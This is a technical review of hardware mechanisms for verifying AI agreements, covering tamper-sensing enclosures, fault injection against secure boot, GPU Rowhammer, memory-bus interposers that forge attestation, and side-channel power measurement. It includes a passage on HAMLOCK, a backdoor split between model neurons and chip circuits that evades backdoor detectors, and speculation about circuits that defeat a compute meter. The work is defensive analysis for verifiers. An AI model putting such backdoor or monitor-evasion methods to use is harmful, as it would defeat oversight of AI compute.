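Götte and Scheuermann make a coarse, cheap mesh harder to attack by spinning it. The computer stays still while a cage of ordinary circuit boards rotates around it, with power and data entering through a hollow shaft. An accelerometer on the cage checks that it keeps turning. At 1,000 revolutions per minute and 10 centimetres from the axis, the acceleration is about 100 times gravity (100 g). Acceleration is proportional to the square of the speed, so halving the speed cuts the reading to a quarter. People can tolerate about 20 g for a few seconds, so an attacker could not rotate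 with the mesh and would have to build a robot to carry out the attack.

Götte and Scheuermann built a prototype to test power transfer, communication and the accelerometer, but unlike the evidence for the radio system, their case that intruders would fail and false alarms would be rare rests mainly on calculation. The strongest earthquakes rarely exceed 0.1 g, and a car's structure experiences more than 10 g only in a crash at 30 kilometres per hour or faster. Both figures are far below the cage's normal 100 g. The known weak spot is the shaft, where the mesh moves slowly and has a hole.

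### Fitting an AI server inside

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that evidence for the practical success of tamper-proofing is limited. None of the four prototypes contained an AI accelerator. Heat is the most obvious obstacle, because a conventional HSM embeds its mesh in resin, which conducts heat badly. Götte and Scheuermann estimate that even under 5 millimetres of thermally conductive resin, a processor can give off only about 30 watts before it overheats, compared with a theoretical 600 watts under a good heatsink with a fan. Nvidia's B200 needs to give off up to 40 times as much heat as the resin allows.

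The spinning mesh has gaps that let air through, but it would take up too much rack space. To turn around the long axis of a server 45 centimetres wide and 9 centimetres high, the mesh would need a diameter of at least 46 centimetres, so each server would take up about five times its normal height in the rack.

Liquid cooling requires pipes, and the opening for a pipe could let an attacker in. A metal cold plate could form part of the enclosure's wall so that coolant never enters, but the plate would then need its own sensor. Liquid cooling might help the radio system by removing the fans, though moving coolant could also disturb the signal. Cables create openings too. If a flexHEG guarantee processor encrypts the data before it leaves, tapping the cable reveals little, but an attacker might still push a probe in alongside the cable.

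The choice of boundary determines how many openings the enclosure has and how often staff have to break the seal. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* lists four possible boundaries but doesn't settle which is best.

| Boundary | Heat and cables | Repairs | Nearest prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Every connection crosses it | Repairs elsewhere leave it intact | Impedance sensing, if the chipmaker builds it in |
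| Board | Connectors and a cold plate cross it | Staff can replace a sealed board whole | Capacitive cover, for small boards |
| Tray (one server) | Pipes, power and network cables cross it | A failed fan or drive inside means opening it | Anti-tamper radio |
| Rack | Fewer connections per chip, but larger ones | A fault in any tray means opening it | None |

Suppose 5 per cent of 100,000 chips need a repair inside the enclosure each year, which makes 5,000 repairs whatever the enclosure's size. Those repairs expose 5,000 chips if each enclosure holds one chip, but if each holds a rack of 72, every repair exposes all 72 and the average chip is exposed 3.6 times a year. A sealed board containing the AI chip and its guarantee processor, with fans, drives and power supplies outside, therefore looks like the best compromise, although the strongest test results are for a whole server.

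Opening an enclosure for repair also gives an attacker an opportunity. Götte and Scheuermann suggest that the technician carry a cryptographic token that permits one specified machine to shut down during a set period, and that independent witnesses attend if necessary. Under an AI agreement, the verifier would presumably issue the token and send some of the witnesses.

### Twenty-seven false alarms a day

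If 100,000 enclosures each give one false alarm every ten years, there will be 10,000 false alarms a year, or about 27 a day. A training run spread over 10,000 enclosures would have one roughly every nine hours.

One false alarm per enclosure in ten years would already be an excellent rate, but the published tests are much too short to establish it. If false alarms occur at random at a constant rate, researchers need about 30 enclosure-years without one to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is this low. The radio test lasted ten days in one server. Researchers could run 300 enclosures for five weeks, but they would learn nothing about how ageing affects the rate. In real use, false alarms would also come in clusters, since a cooling failure could set off thousands of enclosures at once.

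How much a false alarm matters depends on what it triggers. If the enclosure erases all its secrets and disables the chip, 10 per cent of the chips would stop working each year even if nobody cheated, and few operators would accept that. If the alarm only adds an entry to a protected log, it takes up some of an inspector's time.

An imperfect alarm can still make inspections more productive. Suppose an operator tampers with 1,000 of the 100,000 chips in a year and the sensors detect all of it. About 9 per cent of that year's 11,000 alarms would be real. Inspectors who opened 300 enclosures at random would expect to find 3 altered chips, but they would expect to find about 27 if they chose the 300 from the alarm log.

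### Evidence or erasure

The simplest evidence of tampering requires no electronics or power. Götte and Scheuermann describe how the International Atomic Energy Agency secures nuclear material using seals with random features, such as scratches in metal or blobs of solder. Inspectors record the pattern when they attach the seal and later examine it in a laboratory for changes. A seal like this cannot give a false alarm in the middle of a training run.

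Inspections detect tampering only after a delay. An operator who extracts a chip's signing key the day after one inspection could forge reports until the next. An enclosure that erases the key when it detects tampering would prevent this if it reacted before the attacker reached the key, but its monitoring has to run without interruption. Staat and colleagues say that their system must treat even a brief loss of power as a breach, because an attacker could have altered the monitor in the meantime. A capacitive envelope avoids this problem, since damage to it destroys the key whether or not the power is on.

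Against a covert adversary, who fears being caught, enclosures should probably prioritise leaving evidence of tampering, and Longview Philanthropy suggests backing up the hardware with cameras and inspections. It would also be useful if the enclosure responded to an alarm by erasing only the key the chip uses to sign its reports, leaving the chip running. After a false alarm, someone would have to visit to enrol the chip again, but the chip would still be usable.

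The agreement would have to treat a chip without a key as unverified from the moment its signatures stop. Otherwise an operator could trigger the tamper detection on purpose and use the chip unmonitored until an inspector arrived.

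## Fault-injection experiments on secure boot

Once an operator has opened the enclosure, the chip's remaining protection is its start-up process. Baker and colleagues make secure boot a prerequisite for every check that relies on the AI chip itself, and require it to be at least tamper-evident. Universities, companies and hobbyists have tested secure boot on many commercial chips, often by fault injection, and have repeatedly broken it.

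### From the first instruction to the signed report

AMD's server processors are a well-documented example. Each contains a small separate processor, the AMD Secure Processor, which guards the keys that encrypt customers' virtual machines (complete software environments that share a server). *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, a 2021 paper by Buhren, Krachenfels and two colleagues at the Technische Universität Berlin, describes how the Secure Processor starts up. Each startup step depends on an assumption about the physical chip.

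| Step | What happens | Physical assumption |
|---|---|---|
| First code | The processor runs code that the factory built permanently into read-only memory (ROM) | The factory built the agreed code, and nobody can alter it |
| Public key | The ROM code loads AMD's public key from ordinary flash memory and compares its hash, a short fingerprint, with one in the ROM | The comparison gives the right answer |
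| Signature check | The ROM code uses this key to check the next piece of software | The processor obeys the result |
| Next stage | The approved software starts and checks the software after it | The software that runs is the software that passed the check |
| Measurement | The firmware records a hash of the virtual machine's initial state | The firmware doing the recording is genuine |
| Attestation | The chip signs the measurement with a private key derived from secrets in its fuses | Nobody else has read those secrets |

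An attacker who takes control at an early boot step also controls the later ones, and the measurement may not expose the change. In AMD's design, the measurement covers the customer's virtual machine but not the Secure Processor's firmware, so an attestation report still passes the customer's check after someone has replaced that firmware.

A valid signature shows only that the manufacturer once approved the software. Old versions with known flaws still have valid signatures, so an operator could reinstall one on purpose. Rollback protection is meant to prevent this. A chip can store the lowest acceptable version number in a counter that only goes up, and refuse anything older.

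AMD's newer scheme ties the signing key to the version. The chip starts from a secret s₂₅₅ and, for firmware version v, applies a one-way hash H to it 255 − v times:

s_v = H(H(… H(s₂₅₅) …)), with 255 − v applications of H.

Version 8 therefore gets a secret that the chip has hashed 247 times, and version 7 gets the same secret hashed once more. Firmware that has the secret for version 8 can compute the one for version 7, but the reverse would require inverting the hash. Old firmware cannot sign as new firmware, so a verifier can require a minimum version. The full scheme repeats this process for eight version numbers in turn.

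### How a sound check fails

After a signature check passes or fails, the processor has to act on the result. No known attacker can forge the signature, but the processor's response to the check may depend on a single instruction. Chips compute correctly only within certain ranges of voltage, clock stability, temperature and electromagnetic field. A brief excursion outside these ranges can flip a bit, corrupt an instruction or make the processor skip one. If the processor skips the instruction that halts start-up after a failed check, it runs the unsigned software, even though the signature scheme itself is unbroken.

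Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton showed in 1997 that computing errors can reveal a cryptographic key, and published a journal version, *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations*, in 2001. Many devices speed up RSA, a common type of digital signature, by calculating separately with two secret primes p and q, whose product N is public. If an error spoils only the half that uses q, the faulty signature s, raised to the public exponent e, still matches the message m modulo p but not modulo q. The greatest common divisor of s^e − m and N is then p, from which an attacker can compute the private key. A device can guard against this by checking each signature before releasing it.

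According to *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021), smart-card makers began adding countermeasures against fault injection around 2000. Makers of larger chips were slower. Hackers used faults to break into the PlayStation 3, the Xbox 360 and the Nintendo Switch. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, lists a 2016 Black Hat Europe talk on bypassing secure boot.

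### Two experiments in Berlin

Bittner and colleagues tested the successor to the Nvidia Tegra X1, the chip in the Nintendo Switch, to find out whether the X1's weakness was an isolated case. In the same year and at the same university, Buhren and Krachenfels tested AMD's Secure Processor. Both teams injected faults by disturbing the supply voltage.

| | Bittner and colleagues | Buhren and Krachenfels |
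|---|---|---|
| Target | Nvidia Tegra X2, used in Tesla and Mercedes cars | AMD Epyc server processors of three generations (Zen 1 to Zen 3) |
| Access | Physical access to the circuit board | Physical access to a server, or to any processor of the same type; about $42 of equipment |
| Outcome | Ran their own code with the highest privileges; extracted the boot code and decryption keys | Ran their own code on the Secure Processor; extracted the keys that sign attestation reports |
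| Time per success, after preparation | Usually under 2 seconds | 13.5 to 46.5 minutes on average |
| Vendor's reply | Nvidia reproduced the attack, confirmed that it affects this chip and earlier ones, and said newer Tegra chips have countermeasures | AMD acknowledged the findings but made no official statement |

In the Tegra experiment, the fault reopened a factory test interface that accepts unsigned code and that Nvidia disables in the chips it sells. Designers therefore have to harden every decision that could let unsigned code run, not only the signature check.

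The AMD result is worse for an AI agreement, because the researchers could forge attestation reports for a machine they had never touched, using a key from a processor they had bought. The rollback scheme did not prevent this, because the key depends on the version number the software declares, regardless of what the software does. Anyone who can run their own code at this stage can declare version 255 and obtain s₂₅₅, which yields the keys for every version. Buhren and Krachenfels concluded that remote attestation "must be considered broken" on all three generations.

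No public experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested the secure boot of a data-centre AI accelerator by fault injection. The nearest work has different targets. For example, heise online's *GPUBreach* describes bit flips in Nvidia GPU memory. Outsiders rarely test high-performance chips. Hardware-security academics told Baker and colleagues that companies seldom ask leading laboratories to attack their products. When Baker and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had no bug bounty programme. Such experiments also risk destroying an accelerator that costs around $30,000, which is expensive for a university.

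The Berlin results show that two major chip designers sold complex processors without adequate protection about 20 years after smart cards got it. They do not show that today's accelerators are vulnerable.

### Defences

The simplest software defence is to check twice. On the Zen 3 processor, about 0.13 per cent of attempts succeeded once the researchers found good settings, and a success took 46.5 minutes on average. If an attacker needed two independent faults of this difficulty in the same start-up, the average wait would rise to about 25 days. That would stop a casual thief, but a state could run the attack on 100 spare chips at once and expect its first success in about six hours. Two faults are also feasible in practice. Jacobs's *Hacker unveils exploit that cracks the "unbreakable" Xbox One* describes a 2026 attack on Microsoft's console that required exactly two.

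Programmers can also encode decisions so that small errors do no harm. If 0 means "reject" and 1 means "accept", one flipped bit reverses the answer. If the two answers are 32-bit patterns that differ in every position, all 32 bits must flip to reverse the answer, and the program can treat any other pattern as an attack. A running counter can confirm that the program has passed through each step in order. Bittner and colleagues found most of these measures in leaked boot code for a revised Tegra X1, but the X2 lacked them.

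Hardware sensors are designed to detect the disturbance itself. Smart cards commonly have voltage monitors, and Nvidia has patented a design in which circuits on separate power supplies monitor one another. Both Berlin teams call this promising but warn that some voltage disturbances might cause errors without setting off a particular sensor. Attackers can use electromagnetic pulses or lasers instead.

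For chips already in service, Nvidia suggested covering the sensitive parts of the board with tough resin and metal shielding. This is a small-scale version of the enclosures described earlier. An attacker who needs only one chip could get around this protection by moving the chip to a custom board.

Giving each chip its own signing key limits the damage from a successful attack, because extracting one key does not reveal the others. Buhren and Krachenfels go further and propose deriving the key from a hash of the software instead of its version number. An attacker's code would then get a key that matches only that code, and no verifier would accept it. But even a minor software update would change the key, so a treaty registry would need a new entry for each chip after every update.

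### Scoring a defence

An attacker can stop after finding one fault that works reliably, whereas an evaluator must determine how far the weakness extends. *GlitchLab* (2026), which presents a tool that automates the search, describes an analyst who continues after the first fault, measures how often it recurs, and maps the range of settings that a countermeasure must cover. The analyst may also have source code and debugging access, which speed up the search.

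The success rate per attempt is a poor measure without the speed of the attempts. A fault that works 1 per cent of the time at 100 attempts a second succeeds about once a second, while one that works 10 per cent of the time at three attempts a second takes more than three seconds on average. For detectors, engineers report coverage, the share of errors caught. *Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor With End-to-End Design Automation* (2025) cites an encryption circuit with coverage between 99.1 and 99.99 per cent. Even at 99.99 per cent, one error in 10,000 escapes, and the Berlin team made 486,695 attempts on a single Zen 3 processor. High coverage is therefore much more useful if the chip also limits the number of attempts, for instance by locking after repeated alarms.

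Raspberry Pi invited the public to attack its RP2350 microcontroller between August and December 2024. In *Laser Fault Injection on a Budget* (2025), courk bypassed the chip's secure boot with a single laser-induced fault. Raspberry Pi then released a revised chip that addressed several of the findings. Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) reports that researchers used a laser to reopen permanently disabled debugging access on the revised chip, then recovered a stored secret. The chip detects disturbances of its clock and power supply, but the researchers used light. This attack required physical access, about $250,000 of laboratory equipment and destructive preparation of the chip.

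The last requirement would help a treaty inspector, because damage to a chip is evidence of tampering. However, it offers no protection if the operator damages a spare chip and the secret it contains also works on other chips.

### What a failed attack proves

A single successful attack refutes a claim that a chip resists attackers with the same access and budget, but only for the version tested. Later versions may be better. Nvidia's statement that newer Tegra chips have countermeasures may well be true, but Bittner and colleagues did not test it.

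A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. If testers make 10,000 attempts at the pace of the Zen 3 experiment, which takes about ten hours, and none succeeds, they can be 95 per cent confident that the success rate at those settings is below about 0.03 per cent. If the true rate were just under that limit, an attack would still succeed after about three and a half hours on average. The result also does not cover settings the testers did not try or techniques they did not have.

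Years without a known break are only weak evidence that secure boot is sound. Microsoft launched the Xbox One in 2013, and its engineers called it the company's most secure product. Markus Gaasedelen presented the first public, reproducible break of its boot ROM in 2026. Under an AI agreement, a lack of reported breaks would be even harder to interpret, because a state that found a flaw in its own chips would have a strong reason not to disclose it.

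Failed attacks are more informative when the testers have the full design, try several techniques and publish how much they covered. An agreement could let each side's laboratories attack samples of the verification hardware before anyone installs it. Each side would have a reason to report weaknesses that the other might exploit, though it might hide any it hoped to use itself.

### One chip or the whole product line

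Boot ROM is permanent so that an operator cannot replace the first code the chip runs, but this also makes its flaws nearly impossible to repair. The Tegra X2 can apply minor corrections stored in its fuses, but Bittner and colleagues say that firmware patches could not easily prevent their attack.

MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026) describes a defect in the chips' USB controller that lets someone holding the phone take over the boot process without fault injection. It affects models from the iPhone XS to the iPhone 11 series. The security firm Paradigm Shift reported the defect to Apple and coordinated publication with the company. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips*, moving to newer hardware is the most effective remedy.

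How much fault injection threatens an agreement depends on the work required to attack each additional chip. If the operator must attack every chip separately and leaves marks each time, random inspections work as described earlier. An implant that repeats the fault at every start-up would be even easier to find because it has to stay in the server.

AMD's signing keys differ from chip to chip, but a customer who accepts any genuine AMD processor will also accept a forgery made with a key stolen from a spare one. A verifier with a registry of chips would reject the spare's key, so the operator would have to extract keys from the registered chips one at a time, which brings back the risk of leaving evidence. The registry turns a flaw in the whole product line into something closer to a separate problem for each chip.

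If one secret serves every chip, or if an attack is quick and leaves no trace, a flaw would remove the verifier's grounds for trusting any report from the affected chip model, including reports from honest operators. Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at $120 billion. During the replacement, the parties would have to rely on evidence from outside the chip.

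O'Gara and colleagues suggest using a variety of chip designs, so that one flaw exposes only a fraction of the chips, and note that operators replace accelerators every few years anyway. Variety helps most when both sides learn of a flaw at the same time. An operator who discovers a flaw first can buy more of the vulnerable model, so an agreement that relies on variety may also need to limit how many chips of any one design each party owns.

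## Attacks on commercial GPUs and AI accelerators

The secure boot of data-centre AI chips remains largely untested in public, but university researchers have found weaknesses in other parts of graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common type of AI accelerator, and in the servers that house them. Some of these weaknesses would help an operator falsify what its chips report.

### Why accelerators are hard to study

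In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) at IBM Research and Ohio State University examined the trusted execution environment of Nvidia's H100, which belongs to the first generation of commercial GPUs to have one. Nvidia publishes overviews of the design, but most of the firmware is closed, and the small processors that handle security appear in diagrams with little explanation. The team worked out what each processor does by intercepting its exchanges with Nvidia's drivers and comparing the results with patents, but they could not settle everything. For instance, an Nvidia talk attributes attestation to one processor, while the patents attribute it to another.

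GPU memory is also hard to examine. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) point out in *GPUHammer* that Nvidia hides physical memory addresses even from a machine's administrator, and that researchers have no open-source test equipment for recent GPU memories. The largest AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory dies in the same package as the processor. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024), a survey written mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, notes that this arrangement leaves no exposed wires between processor and memory for an attacker to tap. An attacker would have to open the package, and Gu and colleagues say this has a high chance of ruining the chip, which would be an expensive loss for a university.

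Frontier training also depends on links between chips, but there is less public evidence about them. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), NVLink, the H100's direct link to other GPUs, carries data unencrypted, so protected workloads have to send their data through the host computer instead. Gu and colleagues could test only one GPU at a time because the protected mode on their eight-GPU server did not support using more than one.

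Most of this research concerns Nvidia's products. *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*, a 2025 University of Florida survey by Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, finds that researchers have paid little attention to Google's TPUs or to the language-model chips made by Groq and SambaNova. The scarcity of published attacks on those chips is therefore not evidence that they are safer.

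### Where an attacker can reach

Lee and colleagues classify hardware attacks by which part of the system the attacker can reach.

| Point of attack | Examples | What differs for AI accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and connections outside the chip | Reading or changing data on the wires; flipping stored bits | HBM removes the exposed wires, but the host computer still has ordinary memory modules |
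| The chip itself | Measuring power draw or emissions; disturbing the voltage or clock; probing circuits | Many units compute at once and blur the measurements; operations take predictable times |
| Design and manufacture | Adding a malicious circuit, or hardware trojan | Designers may rely on outside suppliers for circuit blocks and on outside factories |

An AI model is also a much larger secret than a cryptographic key of 128 or 256 bits. Lee and colleagues say that attackers therefore often settle for a model's general structure, which they can sometimes infer from emissions. The model's size helps a company protect it but does little for a verifier, who relies on the chip's signing key, which isn't any longer in an accelerator than in other chips.

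### Flipping bits from software

Memory chips store bits as small electric charges that leak away, so the chips have to refresh them many times a second. If a program accesses one row of memory often enough, the charge in nearby rows leaks faster and a bit may flip before the next refresh. Researchers have used this effect, called Rowhammer, against ordinary computers for over a decade. An attacker only needs to be able to run a program on the machine.

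Lin and colleagues were the first to demonstrate Rowhammer on a discrete GPU, the Nvidia A6000. The A6000 is a workstation model with GDDR6 memory, and cloud companies also offer it. The researchers found eight bit flips across four memory banks. Each flip required at least 12,300 accesses to one row between refreshes.

A single bit flip can ruin a model. A 16-bit floating-point number has five exponent bits, which set its scale. Changing the highest of these from 0 to 1 normally multiplies the number by 2^16, or 65,536, so a model weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. The researchers tried four flips on image classifiers. Two hit this bit, and one of those cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26 to 0.08 per cent. The other two hit less important bits and did almost no harm. The accuracy reported after each flip is the worst of 50 attempts per model, but with one of the damaging flips, eight attempts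 were enough to destroy more than 99 per cent of the models' accuracy on average.

An operator has little reason to ruin its own models. The concern under an AI agreement is that a program could alter memory it should not be able to reach, such as a record of how much the chip has computed. Later attacks, including GeForge, GPUBreach and GDDRHammer, came closer to this by corrupting the tables that determine which memory each program may use. The attacker could then take control of the whole computer.

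Nvidia confirmed the original problem and recommends turning on error-correcting code (ECC), which costs up to 10 per cent of speed in AI tasks. The A6000 adds one check byte to every 16 bytes of data. With it, the GPU can correct one wrong bit and detect two, but three may go unnoticed. This was an adequate defence while flips were rare. If F flips fall at random in a gigabyte that contains W of these 16-byte blocks, the expected number of pairs in the same block is about

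F² / 2W, where W is about 67 million.

GPUHammer produced 16 bit flips per gigabyte, a rate that gives about two double errors per million gigabytes. The number of double errors grows with the square of the flip rate, so an attack that flips more bits could quickly overwhelm the defence.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) raised the rate to 114,488 flips per gigabyte on the A6000 and 377,552 on the related A5000. Across four banks on each of four GPU models, the researchers found 387 double errors and two triple errors. The number of double errors is close to the roughly 335 that the formula predicts from chance alone. These counts come from tests with ECC off. With ECC on, the A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and the researchers still took control of the host.

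The attack took four days to prepare and less than two minutes to carry out. One version relied on a triple error that ECC missed. Another used double errors, which the GPU detected, but the GPU took about 10 milliseconds to stop the program and the attack needed less than one millisecond. This second version worked only if the host had switched off a protection that limits which memory a device can reach. Designers of tamper-responsive chips face a similar problem, since detecting an attack is of little use if the chip responds too late.

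Neither team observed a bit flip in HBM. GPUHammer failed on the A100, a data-centre chip, and *GPUThor* reports no flips on the A30, which also uses HBM, or on the L4 and L40. Error correction inside some HBM chips may have hidden flips, and other access patterns might work. Neither paper describes a test on an H100 or later flagship data-centre chips, so it is still an inference that these attacks threaten the chips an agreement would cover.

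A careful designer would still keep the compute count out of any memory the operator's programs can reach. A verifier could also ask for the GPU's error records. The A6000 retires a row of memory after an uncorrectable error and is marked defective after nine such errors in one bank or 512 in all. These records would expose a clumsy attacker, but they omit triple errors that get past ECC.

### Nvidia's protected mode

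The H100's TEE works with one on the host's CPU, or main processor. A protected virtual machine on the CPU and the GPU establish secret keys, which they use to exchange encrypted data through shared memory that the operator can see. For attestation, the GPU signs a report containing up to 64 measurements of its firmware and settings. The customer's software compares these with approved values downloaded from Nvidia, and checks with another Nvidia service that the GPU's certificates are still valid. Rival states using this system would both have to trust Nvidia's closed firmware and its list of approved values.

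Gu and colleagues tested the system on a real H100 server. Switching on the protected mode hid nearly all of the GPU's control registers from the host, but 1,042 still returned data, and Nvidia has not explained what they all do. The researchers then traced six routes that data takes between the CPU and the GPU. On the main command route, the GPU and the driver encrypt the contents of each command but leave the surrounding information readable. An operator could see when commands were sent, and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop some of them. The operator could also infer something about a transfer's size from how long it took.

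These leaks are modest, and the researchers did not extract a key or a customer's data. They could not assess the route for AI programs and model weights because the software that controls it is closed. They reported their findings to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the exposed information. Their work is the closest look so far at a data-centre AI chip's protections, but a verifier would still have to trust substantial parts of the system.

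### Tapping the host's memory

HBM sits inside the GPU's package, but the host CPU uses memory modules that plug into sockets. An attacker can place an interposer, a small circuit board, between a module and its socket to watch or alter the traffic. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that this method can reveal a protected program's pattern of memory use. People who relied on TEEs could still argue that such attacks needed a well-equipped laboratory, since published estimates put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000.

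Three university projects in 2025 undermined that argument. The first two, WireTap and Battering RAM, used interposers that cost between $50 and $1,000, according to Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment. The third, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, then extended the WireTap approach to newer memory.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | Georgia Tech, Purdue | KU Leuven, Birmingham | Georgia Tech, Purdue |
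| Target | Intel servers with DDR4 memory | Intel servers with DDR4 memory | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory |
| Access | Physical; the interposer only listens | Physical; the interposer redirects memory accesses | Physical; the interposer only listens |
| Outcome | Extracted the key behind attestation reports | Read and changed protected memory | Extracted Intel attestation keys and a signing key from a protected AMD virtual machine |

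These servers encrypt their memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always looks the same in encrypted form. If a location can hold only 16 values, an observer will see 16 patterns. Someone who learns which pattern belongs to which value can read the data without breaking the cipher. Intel's earlier TEEs for personal computers did not have this weakness, but they could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel accepted weaker encryption to protect up to a terabyte.

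The attack also undermined attestation for Nvidia GPUs, although Chuang and colleagues did not break a GPU. A remote customer normally receives the GPU's report through the protected virtual machine on the CPU. With a stolen Intel key, the researchers could make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. That machine then presented a genuine report from a GPU in another computer as its own, while the actual work ran without any TEE.

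Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on real server processors and against software that companies use. Nobody has tested it against a monitoring system built for an AI agreement, because no such system exists. But an operator that could present borrowed reports this way could run a forbidden workload on one set of GPUs and send the verifier reports from another.

With a registry, the operator would have to extract a key from each registered host, as with the AMD keys in the Berlin experiment. At eight GPUs per host, as in the server that Gu and colleagues used, 100,000 GPUs need 12,500 hosts. Extracting a key took up to 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. At that pace, one set of equipment could extract every key in about 13 months, and ten sets could do it in under six weeks. An interposer is easy to see while it is in place,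 but the operator could remove it afterwards and keep the key. Inspectors would then probably find nothing wrong with the server unless a seal had recorded that someone opened it.

### Threat models that trust the operator

Intel's security announcement in response to the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), maintains the company's earlier position that its products are not meant to stop physical interposer attacks. AMD's response, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), gives the same reason for not planning a fix. Intel also told the researchers that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing CPUs with an update.

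According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's threat model covers an attacker who taps the connection between CPU and GPU or removes the GPU from the server. It excludes one who opens the package to reach the memory inside, where the H100 keeps data unencrypted. Descriptions of TEEs often suggest broader protection. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) describes a TEE as preventing access even by "the physical hardware owner", and Islam and colleagues include physical attacks among the threats that the H100 is built to resist.

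Excluding physical attacks makes commercial sense. A cloud company has a reputation to protect and little to gain from soldering circuits onto its own servers to spy on a customer. Customers mostly want protection from hackers and rogue administrators, and they can rely on the company to guard the building.

Under an AI agreement, the verifier worries that the operator who guards the building may be the attacker, a possibility these threat models leave out. A manufacturer can therefore learn of a physical attack and decline to fix the vulnerability without breaking any promise, as AMD did. A product can also meet every security claim its maker has published and still be unsuitable for verifying compliance with a treaty.

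Some blockchain services already use TEEs to stop operators from cheating. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum system, relies on Intel's TEE to prevent operators from exploiting users' transactions. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could extract its secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. Such services have since begun checking that a machine is in a reputable data centre, or accepting only listed CPUs in secure locations. An agreement could not copy this remedy, because the party being checked owns the data centre. It would have to secure the site another way, for instance by using sealed servers that inspectors visit.

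### A backdoor split between model and chip

Besides the operator, a state that designs or manufactures its own AI chips may be a suspect, because it could build a weakness into them. HAMLOCK, an attack developed at the universities of Tennessee and Florida, shows how small that weakness could be. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* describes how the attack divides a backdoor between an AI model and the chip that runs it.

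On the software side, the attacker adjusts at most three of the model's neurons so that they give unusually high values when an image contains a chosen trigger, such as a small coloured square. With this change alone, the model still classifies the image correctly. On the hardware side, one added circuit detects these values, and a second then shifts the model's output towards the wrong answer. The attacker needs to know the model's weights and have access to the chip's design or manufacture.

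The simplest version of the attack misclassified every triggered image on all four test datasets. Without the malicious circuits, the altered model misclassified fewer than 1 per cent of them. Neural Cleanse and MNTD, two tools that look for backdoors in models, detected no backdoor because the model behaves normally without the circuits. The circuits increased the chip's area by at most about 0.1 per cent and its power use by at most a few per cent.

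Commercial design software estimated the hardware figures for an old 45-nanometre manufacturing process. The tests covered image classifiers on specialised chips for phones, cars and similar devices, so they do not show that the attack would work on a data-centre GPU. Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, expects the method to work on large language models too, and his group is now studying them.

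A different use of the same idea would be a greater threat to an agreement. A circuit that can recognise a signal from a model and change an output might instead stop a compute meter from counting. A verifier who tested the meter with ordinary models would get correct results. Nobody has demonstrated this attack, but the possibility is a reason to test the chip and its software together. Bhunia recommends checking the finished silicon for malicious circuits and monitoring the model's behaviour while it runs.

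### Repairing a flaw or guarding against it

Manufacturers can fix some of these weaknesses in later products. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that Nvidia's B100, the H100's successor, encrypts both HBM and NVLink traffic, although no cloud company offered it in protected mode when the paper appeared. Independent researchers would have to examine how Nvidia implements this encryption to determine whether it is secure, since the Intel and AMD servers encrypted their memory too. For Rowhammer, *GPUThor* recommends stronger error correction and memory that counts how often a program accesses each row.

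Islam and colleagues warn that such repairs are usually "point fixes" that stop a known attack but leave room for a new one. Nvidia's recommended defence against GPU Rowhammer, for example, lasted little more than a year. An agreement would therefore need to fund continued attacks on the hardware and set a procedure for updating or replacing it when one succeeds.

Inspection can help detect attacks that exploit some unrepairable flaws. The memory-bus attacks require someone to open the server, so a tamper-evident enclosure around the whole host would show inspectors a broken seal if someone had opened it to steal keys. Sealing only the GPU would leave the host's memory exposed. Rowhammer attacks run in software and would leave the seal intact. To protect against software attacks like these, the verifier would need a repaired chip or a separate monitor that the operator's programs cannot reach.

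None of these experiments shows that an owner can extract the signing key from an H100 or newer GPU. They do show that a verifier cannot assume current products will resist attacks by their owners, particularly when a GPU's report depends on a host CPU whose security a laboratory can defeat for under $1,000. Until manufacturers design products to resist such attacks, an attestation report from these servers is good evidence only if inspectors can also confirm that nobody has opened the servers.

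## Side-channel measurements of neural-network workloads

An operator with a stolen signing key can forge a chip's reports, but the key does not change how much current the chip draws. A verifier could therefore put its own sensor on the power supply and compare the measurements with what the operator declares. Hardware-security researchers have long used such measurements to extract secrets, including AI models. In 2026 several researchers working on AI governance tested whether the same signals can show what a GPU is being used for.

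### Why computation leaves a trace

A chip computes by charging and discharging very small capacitances. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write its power as

P = αCV²f + P_static,

where V is the supply voltage, f is the clock frequency, C is the total capacitance of the logic, and α is the fraction of it that switches in each clock cycle. P_static is the power the chip draws even when nothing switches. Multiplying large matrices keeps most of the arithmetic circuits busy, while waiting for data from memory leaves many of them still, so the current rises and falls as a program moves from one operation to the next. A changing current also produces a changing magnetic field, which a coil can pick up without touching the wire. Timing carries information too, since a larger layer of a neural network usually takes longer.

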